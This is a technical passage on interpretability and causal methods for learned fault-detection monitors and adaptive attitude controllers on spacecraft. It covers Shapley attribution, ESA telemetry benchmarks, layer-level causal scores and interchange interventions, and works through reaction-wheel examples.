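The labelled activations may not always matter to the alarm, which depends on what the decoder fails to rebuild. If part of an anomaly lies in a direction that the dense layer barely amplifies, little of it reaches the latent vector, so the decoder cannot rebuild it and the error rises. The peephole's first step drops these weakly amplified directions, and could drop the part of the anomaly that triggered the alarm with them. The good results for impulses and noise show that enough information often survives.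 Engineers could test whether the labelled activations matter by copying some of them from a healthy window into a faulty one (an interchange intervention) and measuring how the reconstruction error changes.

The bias towards the first wheel is a failure of isolation, the "I" in FDIR. Naming the wrong wheel was the most serious error in the failure analysis of the example satellite.

Capelli and colleagues present the bias as something their method revealed about the autoencoder. This defence is fair, because a plain alarm would have hidden the problem. A supplier who saw these results before launch would know not to let the wheel label control any switching, and to trust the label more for impulses than for offsets.

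The results do not show where the bias arises. It could come from the autoencoder, the choice of 50 directions and 50 clusters, or the matrix of labels. A simple check would be to ignore the peepholes and pick the wheel whose four channels have the largest reconstruction error. If this identified the right wheel, the autoencoder would have preserved the information and the peephole would have lost it. The bias was detectable because the location of each synthetic fault was known, and the same test would reveal such a bias in any other method of naming wheels.

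Penacho Riveiros and colleagues avoid the difficulty by analysing each wheel separately, so an alarm can only concern the wheel that supplied the data. Their categories also refer to physical changes, such as a rise in friction that is the same at all speeds, as when solid surfaces rub, or a rise proportional to speed, which suggests a change in the lubricant. An engineer can check either against the friction curve. However, such a monitor detects only friction problems and will miss cases where wheels that should work together stop doing so.

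### Dividing an alarm among the channels

Attribution methods divide responsibility for an alarm among the input channels. The methods that need the least computation use gradients, which measure how much the anomaly score would change if one input changed slightly. In the toy autoencoder, with speed at 0.6 and current at 1.0, the gradient is 0.2 for current and −0.2 for speed. Lowering the current slightly would therefore reduce the score as much as raising the speed by the same amount. The gradients describe the network correctly, but they don't show an engineer which reading is abnormal.

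Gradients also require an unbroken chain of calculations from the input to the alarm. Voldrich and colleagues earlier used a neural network followed by a separate nearest-neighbour classifier, which broke that chain. For Hera, they switched to models trained as a single unit, partly because gradients can then be used for explanation.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. For telemetry, the method starts from a healthy reference window and replaces its channels with the observed ones, one at a time. A channel's Shapley value is the change in the monitor's score when that channel is replaced, averaged over every possible order of replacement. The method intervenes on the monitor's input, which a peephole does not, but the result depends on the reference.

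The toy example uses a healthy reference of 0.5 for both channels. Replacing the reference current with the real one raises the error from 0 to 0.0625, and then replacing the speed lowers it to 0.04. In the other order, replacing the speed raises the error from 0 to 0.0025, and then replacing the current raises it to 0.04. The first row below gives each channel's average change in error over the two orders. The second row uses a faster-spinning healthy wheel as the reference.

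| Healthy reference | Credit to speed | Credit to current |
|---|---|---|
| Both channels at 0.5 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Both channels at 1.0 | 0.04 | 0 |

With the first reference, the explanation attributes the alarm to the current. With the second, a current of 1.0 is normal, so it attributes the alarm entirely to speed, even though the bearing has raised the current. Both calculations are correct, so an explanation is incomplete unless it states its reference. Two operators using different references could investigate different sensors.

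*A Characteristic Function for Shapley-Value-Based Attribution of Anomaly Scores* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) addresses this problem. For each combination of channels, the method searches near the observed values for replacements that make the anomaly score as low as possible, rather than using one fixed reference. In the toy example, if the search can reach a score of zero, speed and current each receive 0.02, which reflects that the two readings conflict and nothing shows which is wrong. In the paper's experiments, treating only channels with positive attributions as anomalous improved localization.

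Computation is also limited on board. With sixteen channels, an exact calculation has to score 65,536 combinations for every alarm. *TGTV* (2026), which applies Shapley values to drone telemetry, groups the data into six time segments, which form only 64 combinations. It uses only two background windows as references, which reduces computation but makes the choice of those two important.

When sensors are correlated, Shapley values can also implicate a healthy one. Blum, Fang and Freytag (2025), in *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization*, simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and added a constant error to only the second. They used each sensor's Shapley value to decide whether that sensor was faulty. As the error grew from 1 to 20 units, the probability of wrongly flagging the healthy first sensor approached one. A test using only the first sensor's reading did not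 get worse as the error grew.

This happens because the anomaly score was high when the two readings were jointly improbable. A healthy reading beside a very wrong one makes an improbable pair, so the healthy sensor receives part of the credit. This credit grows with the square of the faulty sensor's error and eventually passes any fixed threshold. The ranking can still be right, since the faulty sensor receives about twice as much credit if the healthy one reads exactly its average. Blum and colleagues also proved that, under their model, Shapley values for independent sensors lead to the same decisions as each sensor's own score, which takes much less computation. The proof and the simulations use an idealized detector whose probabilities are known exactly, so the size of the effect in a trained autoencoder is uncertain. But wheel telemetry has many correlated channels, and Voldrich and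 colleagues left temperature out of their monitor partly because it followed current and torque so closely.

These scores are easily read as physical explanations, as happened with ESA's Euclid telescope. *Machine learning-driven Anomaly Detection and Forecasting for Euclid Space Telescope Operations* (2024) used Shapley values to explain unusual temperatures in one telemetry channel. The most important inputs were the current reading of one other temperature channel and day-old readings of two more. The study suggests that heat takes about a day to flow between the parts. This is plausible, but uneven warming by sunlight could produce the same scores, just as it can mislead causal discovery. Engineers would need a thermal model or a heater test to confirm the heat flow.

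### Results on ESA's public telemetry

Synthetic faults make anomaly detection look easier than it is. ESA's benchmark uses real telemetry from two missions, with events labelled by experts. According to *Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection in Spacecraft Telemetry on Edge Devices* (2026), it contains 844 annotated events, of which only 148 are anomalies. Most of the others are rare but normal operations. The second mission has 613 rare normal events and 31 anomalies, so if a monitor flagged every unusual event and nothing else, about one in 21 alarms would be a real anomaly.

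Researchers usually report precision, the share of alarms that are correct, and recall, the share of events that the monitor finds. The F0.5 score combines them and gives more weight to precision, because false alarms waste engineers' time.

*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder for the first mission and a clustering method for the second, both retrained every month on the previous month's telemetry, without labels. The autoencoder reached a precision of 0.852 but a recall of 0.408, so most of its alarms were right, but it missed more than half of the events. The clustering method had a precision of 0.721 and a recall of 0.621.

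In *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) trained supervised networks on labelled events. The best network on the first mission was a graph attention network, which learns how much weight to give related channels. It had a precision of 0.832 and a recall of 0.627 with all channels, but its recall was only about 0.01 with six channels.

| Method | Labels needed | F0.5, first mission | F0.5, second mission |
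|---|---|---|---|
| Best models in the original benchmark, all channels | Not stated | 0.061 | 0.241 |
| Earlier industrial system, PitIA | No | 0.424 | 0.882 |
| Alcarria and colleagues | No | 0.700 | 0.698 |
| Graph attention network, all channels | Yes | 0.781 | – |
| Supervised models with selected channels | Yes | 0.786 | 0.949 |

The rows are not directly comparable because the studies divided the data differently. Alcarria and colleagues also examined both complete missions before explaining why they chose a different method for each, which an operator of a new satellite could not do. Supervised methods have the higher scores here, and they are the only ones EASA would initially accept above its lowest safety-related level, but a new satellite has no labelled failures of its own to train them on.

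Alcarria and colleagues' methods had much higher false-alarm rates than the 0.1% in the peephole study. They wrongly flagged 2.3% of normal samples in the first mission and 19.9% in the second, equivalent to about half an hour and almost five hours a day. They merge alarms less than six hours apart into one event, so an operator would see far fewer separate alarms than these rates suggest.

Monthly retraining could also hide a worn bearing. If friction triples over ten months, it rises by about 12% a month. Each new model would learn last month's higher friction as normal, so its errors would reflect only the latest small increase. An operator could keep an early model running alongside the current one and compare their errors, or track friction directly.

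The scores in the table measure detection, not explanation. ESA anonymised the telemetry, so researchers cannot use the channels' physical meaning, and outsiders would struggle to check whether a proposed cause made engineering sense.

### Learned monitors in orbit

At least two learned fault-handling systems have run in space, neither of them a large neural network. Both ran on OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite for software experiments, whose mission ended in May 2024.

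The OrbitAI experiment trained models on board the satellite to predict when sunlight might damage the camera lens, so that the satellite could protect it. Labrèche reports that one model had a balanced accuracy of 89%, the average of its success rates on the two classes. *Towards Resilient Intrusion Detection in CubeSats* (2026) identifies the algorithm as AROW, which updates a single set of weights with each example. Such a model is far easier to inspect than an autoencoder because each input has one weight.

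The second system monitored magnetometers and other sensors for anomalies. Despite its title, KP Labs' *On-board anomaly detection from the OPS-SAT telemetry using deep learning* (2022) describes a random forest, a collection of decision trees. The trees use almost twenty features of each telemetry segment, such as length, variance and number of peaks. On test data, the precision was 0.929 and the recall 0.897. KP Labs deployed the software on the satellite but does not report how many real anomalies it found or missed in flight. *The OPS-SAT benchmark for detecting anomalies in satellite telemetry* (Ruszczak, Kotowski and colleagues, 2024) provides a labelled set of the satellite's telemetry with results for 30 algorithms, so others can repeat the comparison on the ground.

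A neural wheel monitor may be tested on the Hera probe. The model by Voldrich and colleagues needs less than 16 kilobytes of working memory for its calculations on the type of processor Hera carries. In October 2025 they had only four months of flight telemetry, with no real anomalies, and listed explanation and deployment on the probe's second processor core as future work. ESA (2026) has since invited outside teams to run experiments on that core for a month in August 2027, once the asteroid mission is complete. The software will run in a protected area for two or three hours at a time, and operators will shut it off if problems appear. The wheel monitor reads telemetry in windows of about six hours, so a session would end before the first window was full unless the monitor could use stored telemetry.

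## Measuring the causal effect of a controller's layers

Operators can shut off an experimental monitor like Hera's without affecting where the probe points, but a change inside the example satellite's corrector moves the spacecraft. This makes the corrector riskier, but also easier to study by intervention. An engineer can alter some of its weights in a simulator and measure how far the satellite strays from its target. Taheri and colleagues did this to decide which layer of their network should keep learning in flight.

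### The average causal effect of a neuron

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, had already treated a trained network as a structural causal model, in which each unit is a variable and the network's own formulas are the equations. The inputs have causes outside the network, and one such cause can affect several inputs. Substituting each layer's equations into the next removes the hidden units, so the outputs depend directly on the inputs.

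For a cause that is either on or off, the average causal effect (ACE) on an outcome y is

ACE = E[y | do(x = 1)] − E[y | do(x = 0)]

where E is the average over everything else that varies. Most network inputs are continuous, so Chattopadhyay's team compared one chosen value, α, with a baseline:

ACE(x_i = α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − baseline

The baseline is the average of the first term over the whole range of α. An input that makes no difference has an ACE of zero at every value of α.

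In a network that multiplies two inputs, y = a · b, each ranging evenly from 0 to 10, setting a to 3 gives an average output of 3 × 5 = 15. The baseline is 5 × 5 = 25, so the average causal effect (ACE) is −10, whatever b is in a particular case. Integrated Gradients, an attribution method that adds up gradients along a path from a reference input, gives a result that depends on b. With a reference of 2 for both inputs, it attributes about 3.5 to a = 3 when b is 5 and about 51 when b is 100. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call this misleading. The ACE does describe the network's general behaviour better, but someone investigating an incident in which b was 100 might want the attribution for that case.

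In one of their experiments, the label of a sequence depended on its first three values. Integrated Gradients attributed some of the prediction to the third value, while the ACE attributed none. The team then replaced each of these three values with random numbers in a million test sequences. Replacing the first changed 1,956 predictions, replacing the second changed 9, and replacing the third changed none, so the network had not been using the third value.

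The basic method assumes that the inputs do not cause one another. The corrector breaks this assumption because its inputs include both the pointing error and the ordinary controller's command, which depends on that error. Setting the error by hand while leaving the command unchanged would create a combination that might never occur in flight. Taheri and colleagues avoid this problem by intervening on the weights instead of the inputs.

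### Learning to compensate for weak wheels

Their model of the spacecraft is

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x) · Λ · u + d

Here x is the state, including attitude and rotation rate, and f describes how the state changes without control. g converts commands into motion, and d is an outside disturbance. Λ contains the effectiveness η of each actuator, which is 1 for a healthy wheel and 0.25 for one that delivers a quarter of the commanded torque.

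The nominal controller is designed for healthy wheels and no disturbance. It calculates the command u_nom from the equations of motion and the tracking error e, the difference between the actual and desired states. The network adds its correction u_NN.

The team simulated many combinations of wheel faults, disturbances and manoeuvres. Each simulated fault was known exactly, so they could calculate the ideal correction and train the network to imitate it. For a single weak wheel with no disturbance, the ideal correction is (1/η − 1) · u_nom, where η is the wheel's effectiveness and u_nom is the original command. This correction equals the original command for a wheel at half effectiveness and is three times the original command for a wheel at a quarter.

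However, the network receives only the tracking error and the nominal command, not η, so the same inputs can require different corrections depending on which wheel is weak and by how much. A network with fixed weights can only output a compromise between these corrections, which is a good reason to adapt the weights during a fault.

Adapting every layer takes more computation and can erase what the network learned in training. Earlier methods often adapted only the last layer. Taheri's team instead wanted to find the layer whose adaptation would help most.

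### Scoring the layers

They represent the controller as a causal chain that runs from the inputs through each layer to the correction, and then to the tracking error a moment later. An intervention adds a random number to every weight in one layer. The random numbers come from a normal distribution with mean zero and spread σ_ℓ, and the score for layer ℓ is

ACE_ℓ = E[‖e‖ | do(W_ℓ + Δ_ℓ)] − E[‖e‖ | W_ℓ]

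where ‖e‖ is the size of the tracking error and Δ_ℓ is the random change. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a fault, a disturbance and a manoeuvre that were absent from the training data.
2. Simulate the complete control loop with the trained weights and record the tracking error.
3. Add random changes to one layer, simulate again, and repeat to get an average.
4. Subtract the error from step 2, do the same for the other layers, and select the layer with the lowest score.

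Running the complete loop matters because the nominal controller may correct or worsen the effect of a changed weight. An attribution based only on the network's output would miss this.

A negative score means that random changes reduced the tracking error on average. Taheri and colleagues interpret the lowest-scoring layer as the one that matters most causally for handling unfamiliar faults.

### Adapting the selected layer

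In flight, only the selected layer changes, according to

dW/dt = Γ · δ · zᵀ − γ · W

Here z is the list of activations entering the layer, and δ is the tracking error after it has been converted into a torque signal and propagated backwards through the later layers. Γ sets the learning speed. The last term, called leakage, pulls every weight towards zero at a rate γ.

With Γ = 2, δ = 0.1, z = 0.5 and γ = 0.1 per second, a single weight of 0.4 grows at 2 × 0.1 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.06 per second. If the error and activation stayed constant, the weight would settle at 1.0, where learning and leakage balance.

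The team's main theorem limits the tracking error at time t:

‖e(t)‖ ≤ exp(−αt/2) · √(2V(0)/λ) + √(2(s + ō)/(αλ))

V(0) combines the initial tracking error with the distance of the weights from their ideal values. The first term decays exponentially at a rate set by α. The second does not decay, so the error eventually stays within a fixed band but need not reach zero. In the second term, s accounts for leakage and the disturbance that the layer cannot cancel, ō accounts for an approximation in the proof, and λ is a constant from the controller's design. (The published formula applies the factor 2 only to s, but the preceding step of the proof gives the version above.) The paper does not calculate the width of the band for the simulated spacecraft.

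### Layer 4 in simulation

In the simulation, each wheel could deliver at most 0.14 newton-metres. The spacecraft had to follow small oscillations in roll and pitch while slowly turning in yaw. Wheel 3 lost 50% of its effectiveness from 10 to 25 seconds, and wheel 2 lost 75% from 20 to 50 seconds.

Layer 4 had the lowest score of the network's six layers. The 2025 version of the work plots the tracking error when layer 1, 4 or 5 is adapted and when no layer is. Adapting layer 4 gave the smallest error of the four cases. Taheri and colleagues list the work as a 2026 paper in *IEEE Control Systems Letters*.

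This result is consistent with the score but is only a weak test of it. A layer picked at random from the three plotted would have had a one-in-three chance of being the best. The text does not give each layer's score, and the comparison covers only one pattern of faults.

The most important missing curve is for layer 6, the last layer, because the paper presents its method as an advance on last-layer adaptation. Without that curve, readers cannot tell whether adaptation beyond the last layer improves pointing. Layer 6 also takes less computation to adapt, with 3 × 15 = 45 weights compared with 15 × 15 = 225 in layer 4.

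### What the score measures

The paper does not examine what its score measures when the random changes are small. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve by its slope and curvature, gives an answer. Let J be the average tracking error as a function of one layer's weights. Then

J(W + Δ) ≈ J(W) + (slope) · Δ + ½ · Δᵀ · H · Δ

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. Increases and decreases in each weight are equally likely, so the slope term averages to zero. What remains is

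ACE_ℓ ≈ ½ · σ_ℓ² · tr(H)

where tr(H) is the sum of the curvatures for the individual weights. For small changes, the score therefore measures how strongly the error curves around the present weights, and ignores how steeply it rises or falls.

Chattopadhyay's definition of causal effect for neurons sets an input to a particular value, so it keeps the direction of the change. The layer score uses a random offset instead, and averaging removes the direction.

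Adaptation depends on direction. Suppose two layers have one weight each, and w is the change in that weight.

| | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 1 − 0.5w | 1 − 2w² |
| Average after random changes with a spread of 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Score | 0 | −0.02 |
| Error after the best change of size 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The score selects B, although a deliberate change to A reduces the error more. An update that follows the slope would start improving A immediately but would leave B unchanged at w = 0, where B's slope is zero.

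If random changes to any layer made tracking worse, every score would be positive, and the layer with the least total curvature would score lowest. A layer with no effect on pointing would score zero and rank first.

The score can also penalise an influential layer because of how it measures error. If the satellite is off by 1° in roll and a weight change moves it 0.1° in pitch, the total error rises to about 1.005° whether the pitch moves up or down. A layer that strongly affects pitch therefore scores worse than one with no effect on it, even though correcting a later fault might require that influence.

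The last layer is unusual because its output is a linear function of its weights, so any curvature must come from the control loop or from the way the error is measured. The layer's score may be a poor indicator of how useful adapting the layer would be. The paper suggests another score, based on how quickly a Lyapunov function, a mathematical measure of tracking error, is falling. At any given state, the last layer's score would then be exactly zero.

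With a finite number of simulations, the slope does not cancel completely. For layer A in the table, random changes with a spread of 0.1 make the error vary by about 0.05 from run to run. It would take about 25 runs to distinguish its score from B's by two standard errors, and about 2,500 with a spread of 0.01. The paper does not report the spread or the number of runs. Testing each random change together with its opposite would cancel the slope, but would still leave only the curvature.

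Layer 4 may still have been a good choice, since large random changes can reveal more than local curvature, and it did better than two alternatives. But with only six layers, engineers could simulate adapting each one under many faults and compare the results. This would also be a causal experiment, and it would test the same intervention they plan to use in flight. The team's plot already makes this comparison for three layers.

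### Where the stability guarantee comes from

The theorem does not depend on the causal score. Its proof covers any layer that meets its assumptions. One assumption is that some constant set of weights for that layer would cancel the fault's effect, except for a limited remainder. The choice of layer can affect the size of this remainder, and so the width of the error band, but the score does not measure the remainder.

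The constant-weight assumption also fits poorly when faults change. In the simulation, two faults began and ended at different times, and each change could require new ideal weights. The theorem can apply to the periods between changes, or it can include the mismatch in the remainder, which widens the guaranteed band.

For every layer except the last, the proof also uses an approximation that is accurate only when the weights are close to their ideal values. It assumes that the resulting error, ō, is bounded. But ō depends on the tracking error and on the weights' distance from their ideal values, and the theorem is supposed to prove that both of these are bounded. A version restricted to small initial errors might avoid this circularity. The last layer doesn't need the approximation because the output is linear in its weights. The theorem is therefore better supported for the last layer,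 which is missing from the plot, than for the layer the team selected.

The proof also refers to limits on the weights. During training, the team used spectral normalisation to keep the norm of each layer's weight matrix (the most the matrix can amplify an input) below 1. With suitable activation functions, the whole network then cannot amplify a change in its input.

The adaptive law does not enforce this limit. Leakage opposes growth, but in the single-weight example the weight still settled at 1.0, and an error twice as large would take it to 2.0. If the activation function is tanh, its output stays between −1 and 1, so that part of the proof still holds, but the paper also permits softplus, whose output has no upper limit.

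Engineers could scale the weights down whenever they exceed a limit, but a limit of 1 per layer might be too strict. For a single wheel at a quarter of its effectiveness, the ideal correction is three times the nominal command, and a network that cannot amplify its input could not produce that correction without rescaling. If engineers allow more amplification, they need to work out how much the rest of the control loop can tolerate.

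Leakage can also erode the training of a healthy satellite's network, because it pulls the weights towards zero rather than towards their trained values. When the tracking error is close to zero, learning almost stops and the weights shrink. At a leakage rate of 0.1 per second, a weight would lose about 99.8% of its value in a minute. If all the weights of layer 4 reached zero, no information could pass through it, and the network would produce the same correction for every input. The growing error would probably restart learning before then, but some of the original training could be lost. Starting adaptation only after a fault, or pulling the weights towards their trained values, would reduce this risk.

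Finally, the theorem's model has no torque limit, but the worn wheel in the earlier example falls short because its motor has reached its maximum current. A larger command won't produce more torque from that wheel, so the corrector has to get the missing torque from the other three wheels, which may have limits of their own.

### Bad fault estimates

If a separate program estimates how much effectiveness each wheel has lost, the nominal controller can allow for the fault directly and leave less for the network to correct. A second theorem gives the condition for this estimate to narrow the guaranteed error band. In simple terms, the largest estimation error, divided by the lowest estimated effectiveness, must be smaller than the largest actual loss of effectiveness.

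Taheri and colleagues tested this with deliberately imperfect estimates. The third and fourth rows below apply their condition to each wheel's figures.

| | Wheel 3 | Wheel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual loss of effectiveness | 50% | 75% |
| Estimated loss | 40% | 45% |
| Estimation error ÷ estimated effectiveness | 0.10/0.60 = 0.17 | 0.30/0.55 = 0.55 |
| Must be smaller than | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Effect on tracking | Better | Worse |

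Both estimates satisfy the condition, but the poor estimate for wheel 2 made tracking worse. This does not contradict the theorem, because lowering the limit on the worst possible error does not guarantee a smaller error in every case. The theorem also assumes that the selected layer can approximate the remaining fault more accurately when less of it remains. An engineer therefore could not rely on the condition to decide whether using an estimate would improve pointing.

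*Data-Driven Probabilistic Fault Detection and Identification via Density Flow Matching* (Ibrahim, Taheri and colleagues, 2026) gives an indication of how accurate a real estimate would be, using a simulated spacecraft with the same masses, wheels and manoeuvre. A network predicts how the spacecraft is likely to move under a given fault, and a search then looks for the fault that best explains the recorded motion. In an example with four weak wheels, the errors in estimated effectiveness averaged 0.041 and were at most 0.06, far smaller than the 0.30 error for wheel 2 above. However, the estimated start of one fault was almost 22 seconds late.

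The problem was harder when sensors also failed. In trials with ten possible fault profiles, Ibrahim and colleagues' method identified the right one 67% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 3.67%. A conventional Kalman filter, extended to estimate faults, was right 70% of the time but had a false-alarm rate of 31%. A controller that automatically acted on the network's answer would have prepared for the wrong fault in a third of these trials.

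Confidence limits could help a controller ignore doubtful estimates. Santra (2026) addresses the same kind of actuator fault by combining an adaptive network with a fault estimator that provides such limits.

### Learning Introspective Control

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) paid for part of the Caltech research through its Learning Introspective Control (LINC) programme. When DARPA (2021) announced LINC, programme manager John-Francis Mergen said that later modifications change a military system's safe operating limits in ways its designers could not have anticipated.

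According to DARPA's page on *LINC* (Learning Introspective Control), the programme aims to develop software that continually compares a vehicle's measured behaviour with a learned model of it. If the difference threatens stability, the software changes the control law and informs the operator. "Introspective" therefore means that the vehicle monitors itself through its sensors, which does not require examining a neural network's internal parts. The page lists ground vehicles, ships, drone swarms and robots as systems of interest.

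Several teams worked on physical vehicles. *Peraton Labs to help develop artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning* (Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2023) reports a $9.3 million contract for uncrewed ground vehicles. Aurora Flight Sciences and MIT tested an adaptive controller on 1.5-metre uncrewed boats before moving to a 5-metre one, according to *Boeing Company's FALCON Program Helps Uncrewed Vehicles Adapt in Unpredictable Situations* (IEN).

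DARPA's *Researchers Develop Missing LINC to Help Vehicles Adapt to Unknowns* (2024) describes tests with US Army robots at Sandia National Laboratories. After high winds damaged one robot's treads, it positioned its body like a sail and used the wind to get up a slope. DARPA presents this as a pleasant surprise, but an aviation certifier would have to treat it as behaviour that no requirement called for.

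*MAGIC-VFM* (2024) reports Caltech's results from the Sandia tests. The full method uses a network to recognise terrain in camera images and adapts only a short list of coefficients applied to the network's output. In a separate indoor test, the team repeatedly cut the speed of a tracked robot's right track by 70%, a fault much like a weak reaction wheel. The average position error was 10.2 centimetres with an ordinary controller, 7.9 with adaptation alone and 7.0 with adaptation and the network, so most of the improvement came from the simpler adaptive part.

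The Sandia team left the terrain network out of the adaptive controller. On a narrow course with hidden track faults, the error in forward speed fell by 42% and the error in turning rate by 19%. The comparison is uneven because the robot moved about 2.5 times more slowly with the new system, and slow movements are usually easier to control. The team also measured the old system against the driver's joystick command but the new one against the planner's smoother path.

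Taheri and colleagues tried selecting a hidden layer by its ACE only in simulation, not in these tests. The controller at Sandia adapted just four numbers, which described how commands affected the robot's forward speed and turning. When the tracks slipped on a ramp, the number for turning rose sharply, so an engineer could see from the log which response had weakened. The planning software also used these numbers to choose paths the damaged robot could follow. The 225 weights in layer 4 have no such individual meanings, and a change in them would not by itself identify the weak wheel.

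## When a causal explanation of a network is correct

Engineers could better interpret a change in layer 4's weights if they knew what the layer computed. The layer-level causal effect ranks layers by how much random changes to them matter, but it doesn't show what any layer computes. A claim such as "this unit estimates how much current a healthy wheel would draw at this temperature" would be a more useful explanation, and causal abstraction is a way to test such claims.

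In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) present causal abstraction as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained networks. They point out that people already know every low-level causal fact about a network, because its weights and formulas account for every output. But that account is too large for anyone to reason with, so the practical problem is to find a simpler one and show that it is faithful to the network.

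### A simple model and a map

The simpler account is itself a causal model, with variables that an engineer understands. Suppose a healthy wheel on the example satellite draws 0.10 amperes at 20 °C and 0.002 amperes more for each degree below that, because cold lubricant is thicker. A sensible monitor would compare the measured current I with the expected current E at temperature T:

E = 0.10 + 0.002 · (20 − T)
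alarm if I − E > 0.06

Now suppose somebody proposes these two lines as an explanation of a small trained network. The network has a hidden unit h and a score s, and raises an alarm when s exceeds 0.06:

h = (20 − T)/50
s = I − 0.10 − 0.10 · h

The explanation also needs a map that states where each variable is in the network. Here, E corresponds to h through E = 0.10 + 0.10 · h. An engineer can confirm this by reading the formulas because the network is so small, but in a network with two million weights the only way is to intervene.

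The test is whether matching interventions have matching effects. If i is an intervention on the network and ω(i) is the corresponding one on the simple model, then

τ(network after i) = simple model after ω(i)

where τ translates the network's values into the model's. If this holds for every intervention that the map covers, the simple model is an abstraction of the network. It need not account for every unit. In an example by Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, an exact abstraction has no variable at all for one layer of four hidden units.

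### Swapping a value between two runs

The standard test is an interchange intervention, which sets part of the network to the value it would have had on a different input. The test uses two telemetry windows, a base and a source. Here the base comes from a worn wheel at 20 °C drawing 0.25 amperes, and the source comes from a healthy wheel at −30 °C drawing 0.20 amperes.

1. Run the network on the source and record h, which is 1.
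2. Run it on the base. There h is 0 and s is 0.15, so the alarm sounds.
3. Run the base again, but overwrite h with 1. Now s is 0.05 and the alarm stops.
4. Make the same swap in the simple model by keeping the current at 0.25 and setting E to 0.20, its value for the source. The excess is 0.05, so there is no alarm.

The network matches the model, but it would also match a worse explanation. The two forgotten lines in the written friction check silenced the alarm for any wheel colder than −20 °C. A rival model could work the same way, with h simply marking the wheel as cold and a cold wheel never triggering an alarm. The table shows the swap repeated with four warm base windows and the same cold source.

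| Current in the base window | Network after the swap | Expected-current model | Cold-exception model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 A | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| 0.20 A | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| 0.25 A | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |
| 0.35 A | Alarm | Alarm | No alarm |

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps after which the network and the simple model give the same output. It is 100% for the expected-current model and 75% for the cold exception.

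The score depends on which swaps the engineers choose. If 99 of 100 base windows had currents of 0.25 amperes or less, as most healthy telemetry would, the cold-exception model would score 99%. Its only error would be on a badly worn wheel in the cold, the case that safety engineers most need to understand. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues note that if the base and source are always the same input, the measure is just ordinary accuracy, which does not test anything inside the network.

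### Activation patching

Many researchers call this operation activation patching. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) describes it as three runs: one on a "clean" input, one on a "corrupted" input, and one that repeats the clean run but replaces a single component's activation with its value from the corrupted run. In the notation of structural causal models, this replacement is do(activation = its corrupted value).

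Researchers usually use patching to locate a behaviour. They measure how far the output moves, without first predicting what it should be. In the wheel monitor, patching h lowers the score from 0.15 to 0.05, so h affects the score. But h would affect it whether h represents an expected current or a cold-wheel exception. To tell these explanations apart, engineers need a model that predicts the result of each swap.

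*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (2025) applies patching to a transformer that does arithmetic. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models, and their many attention heads pass information between positions in the input. The study patched one head at a time, kept those that shifted the output probabilities by more than a fixed threshold, and then patched all the selected heads together. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit.

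A different threshold could give a different circuit. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that the results also depend on the pair of inputs, the size of the patched component and the measure of change. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), researchers typically test only whether a circuit is sufficient for the behaviour and do not claim that it is the smallest one.

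### Two temperature sensors that always agree

Suppose each wheel has two temperature sensors, A and B, in case one fails. Their readings agree in every training window. Four otherwise identical networks could then behave the same throughout training even though one calculates h from A, one from B, one from the average of the two, and one from whichever reading is higher.

The next table gives the scores for the warm, worn wheel drawing 0.25 amperes after values are copied in from the cold window. The alarm sounds when a score is above 0.06.

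| Copied from the cold window | Uses A | Uses B | Averages both | Uses the warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Both temperature readings | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Unit h | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Reading A only | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Reading B only | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Engineers cannot distinguish the four networks using the top three rows. If they took all windows from the training data and swapped either h alone or both readings together, the explanations "the network uses sensor A" and "the network uses sensor B" would each reach 100% interchange accuracy for all four networks. More tests of this kind would not help, because A and B agree in every one.

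Copying one reading separates the networks that rely on A from those that rely on B. It also creates an input unlike any in training, in which the readings from two sensors on the same wheel differ by 50 degrees. Such inputs are often a reason to distrust an intervention, since a network may react to an impossible input in ways unrelated to its normal operation. This input is possible, however, because a failed sensor would produce it.

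Averaging shows why engineers should look at the score as well as the alarm. Neither single copy turns off the alarm, so a test that recorded only alarms would suggest that the network used neither sensor. But each copy moves the score from 0.15 to 0.10, which shows that the network uses both. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) explains that when several causes are each enough for an effect, changing one at a time can miss them all. The same problem arose with the three failed wheels.

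For the network that uses the warmer reading, even the score stays the same, so engineers have to swap in the other direction. If they start from the cold, healthy wheel and copy a warm reading into either sensor, the score rises from 0 to 0.10 and sets off a false alarm. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes the same weakness in searches that only insert corrupted values into a clean run.

The difference matters when a sensor fails. If A sticks at −30 °C on a warm wheel, the network that uses A misses the worn bearing. The wiring diagram shows two sensors, but A is a single point of failure for this function. The averaging network still catches the bearing at 0.25 amperes but would miss a less worn one at 0.20. The network that uses the warmer reading tolerates a sensor stuck cold, but a sensor stuck at 20 °C causes false alarms on a cold, healthy wheel. Comparing A with B before the network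 runs would reveal a disagreement of this size however the network used them, but identifying the wrong reading would require a third sensor.

All four networks fit the training data equally well, so retraining could replace one with another. Engineers should therefore repeat the single-sensor test after each retraining. They could also add windows with one failed sensor to the training data. Neither step requires looking inside the network, because the sensors are inputs that engineers can change separately.

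### Redundancy inside the network

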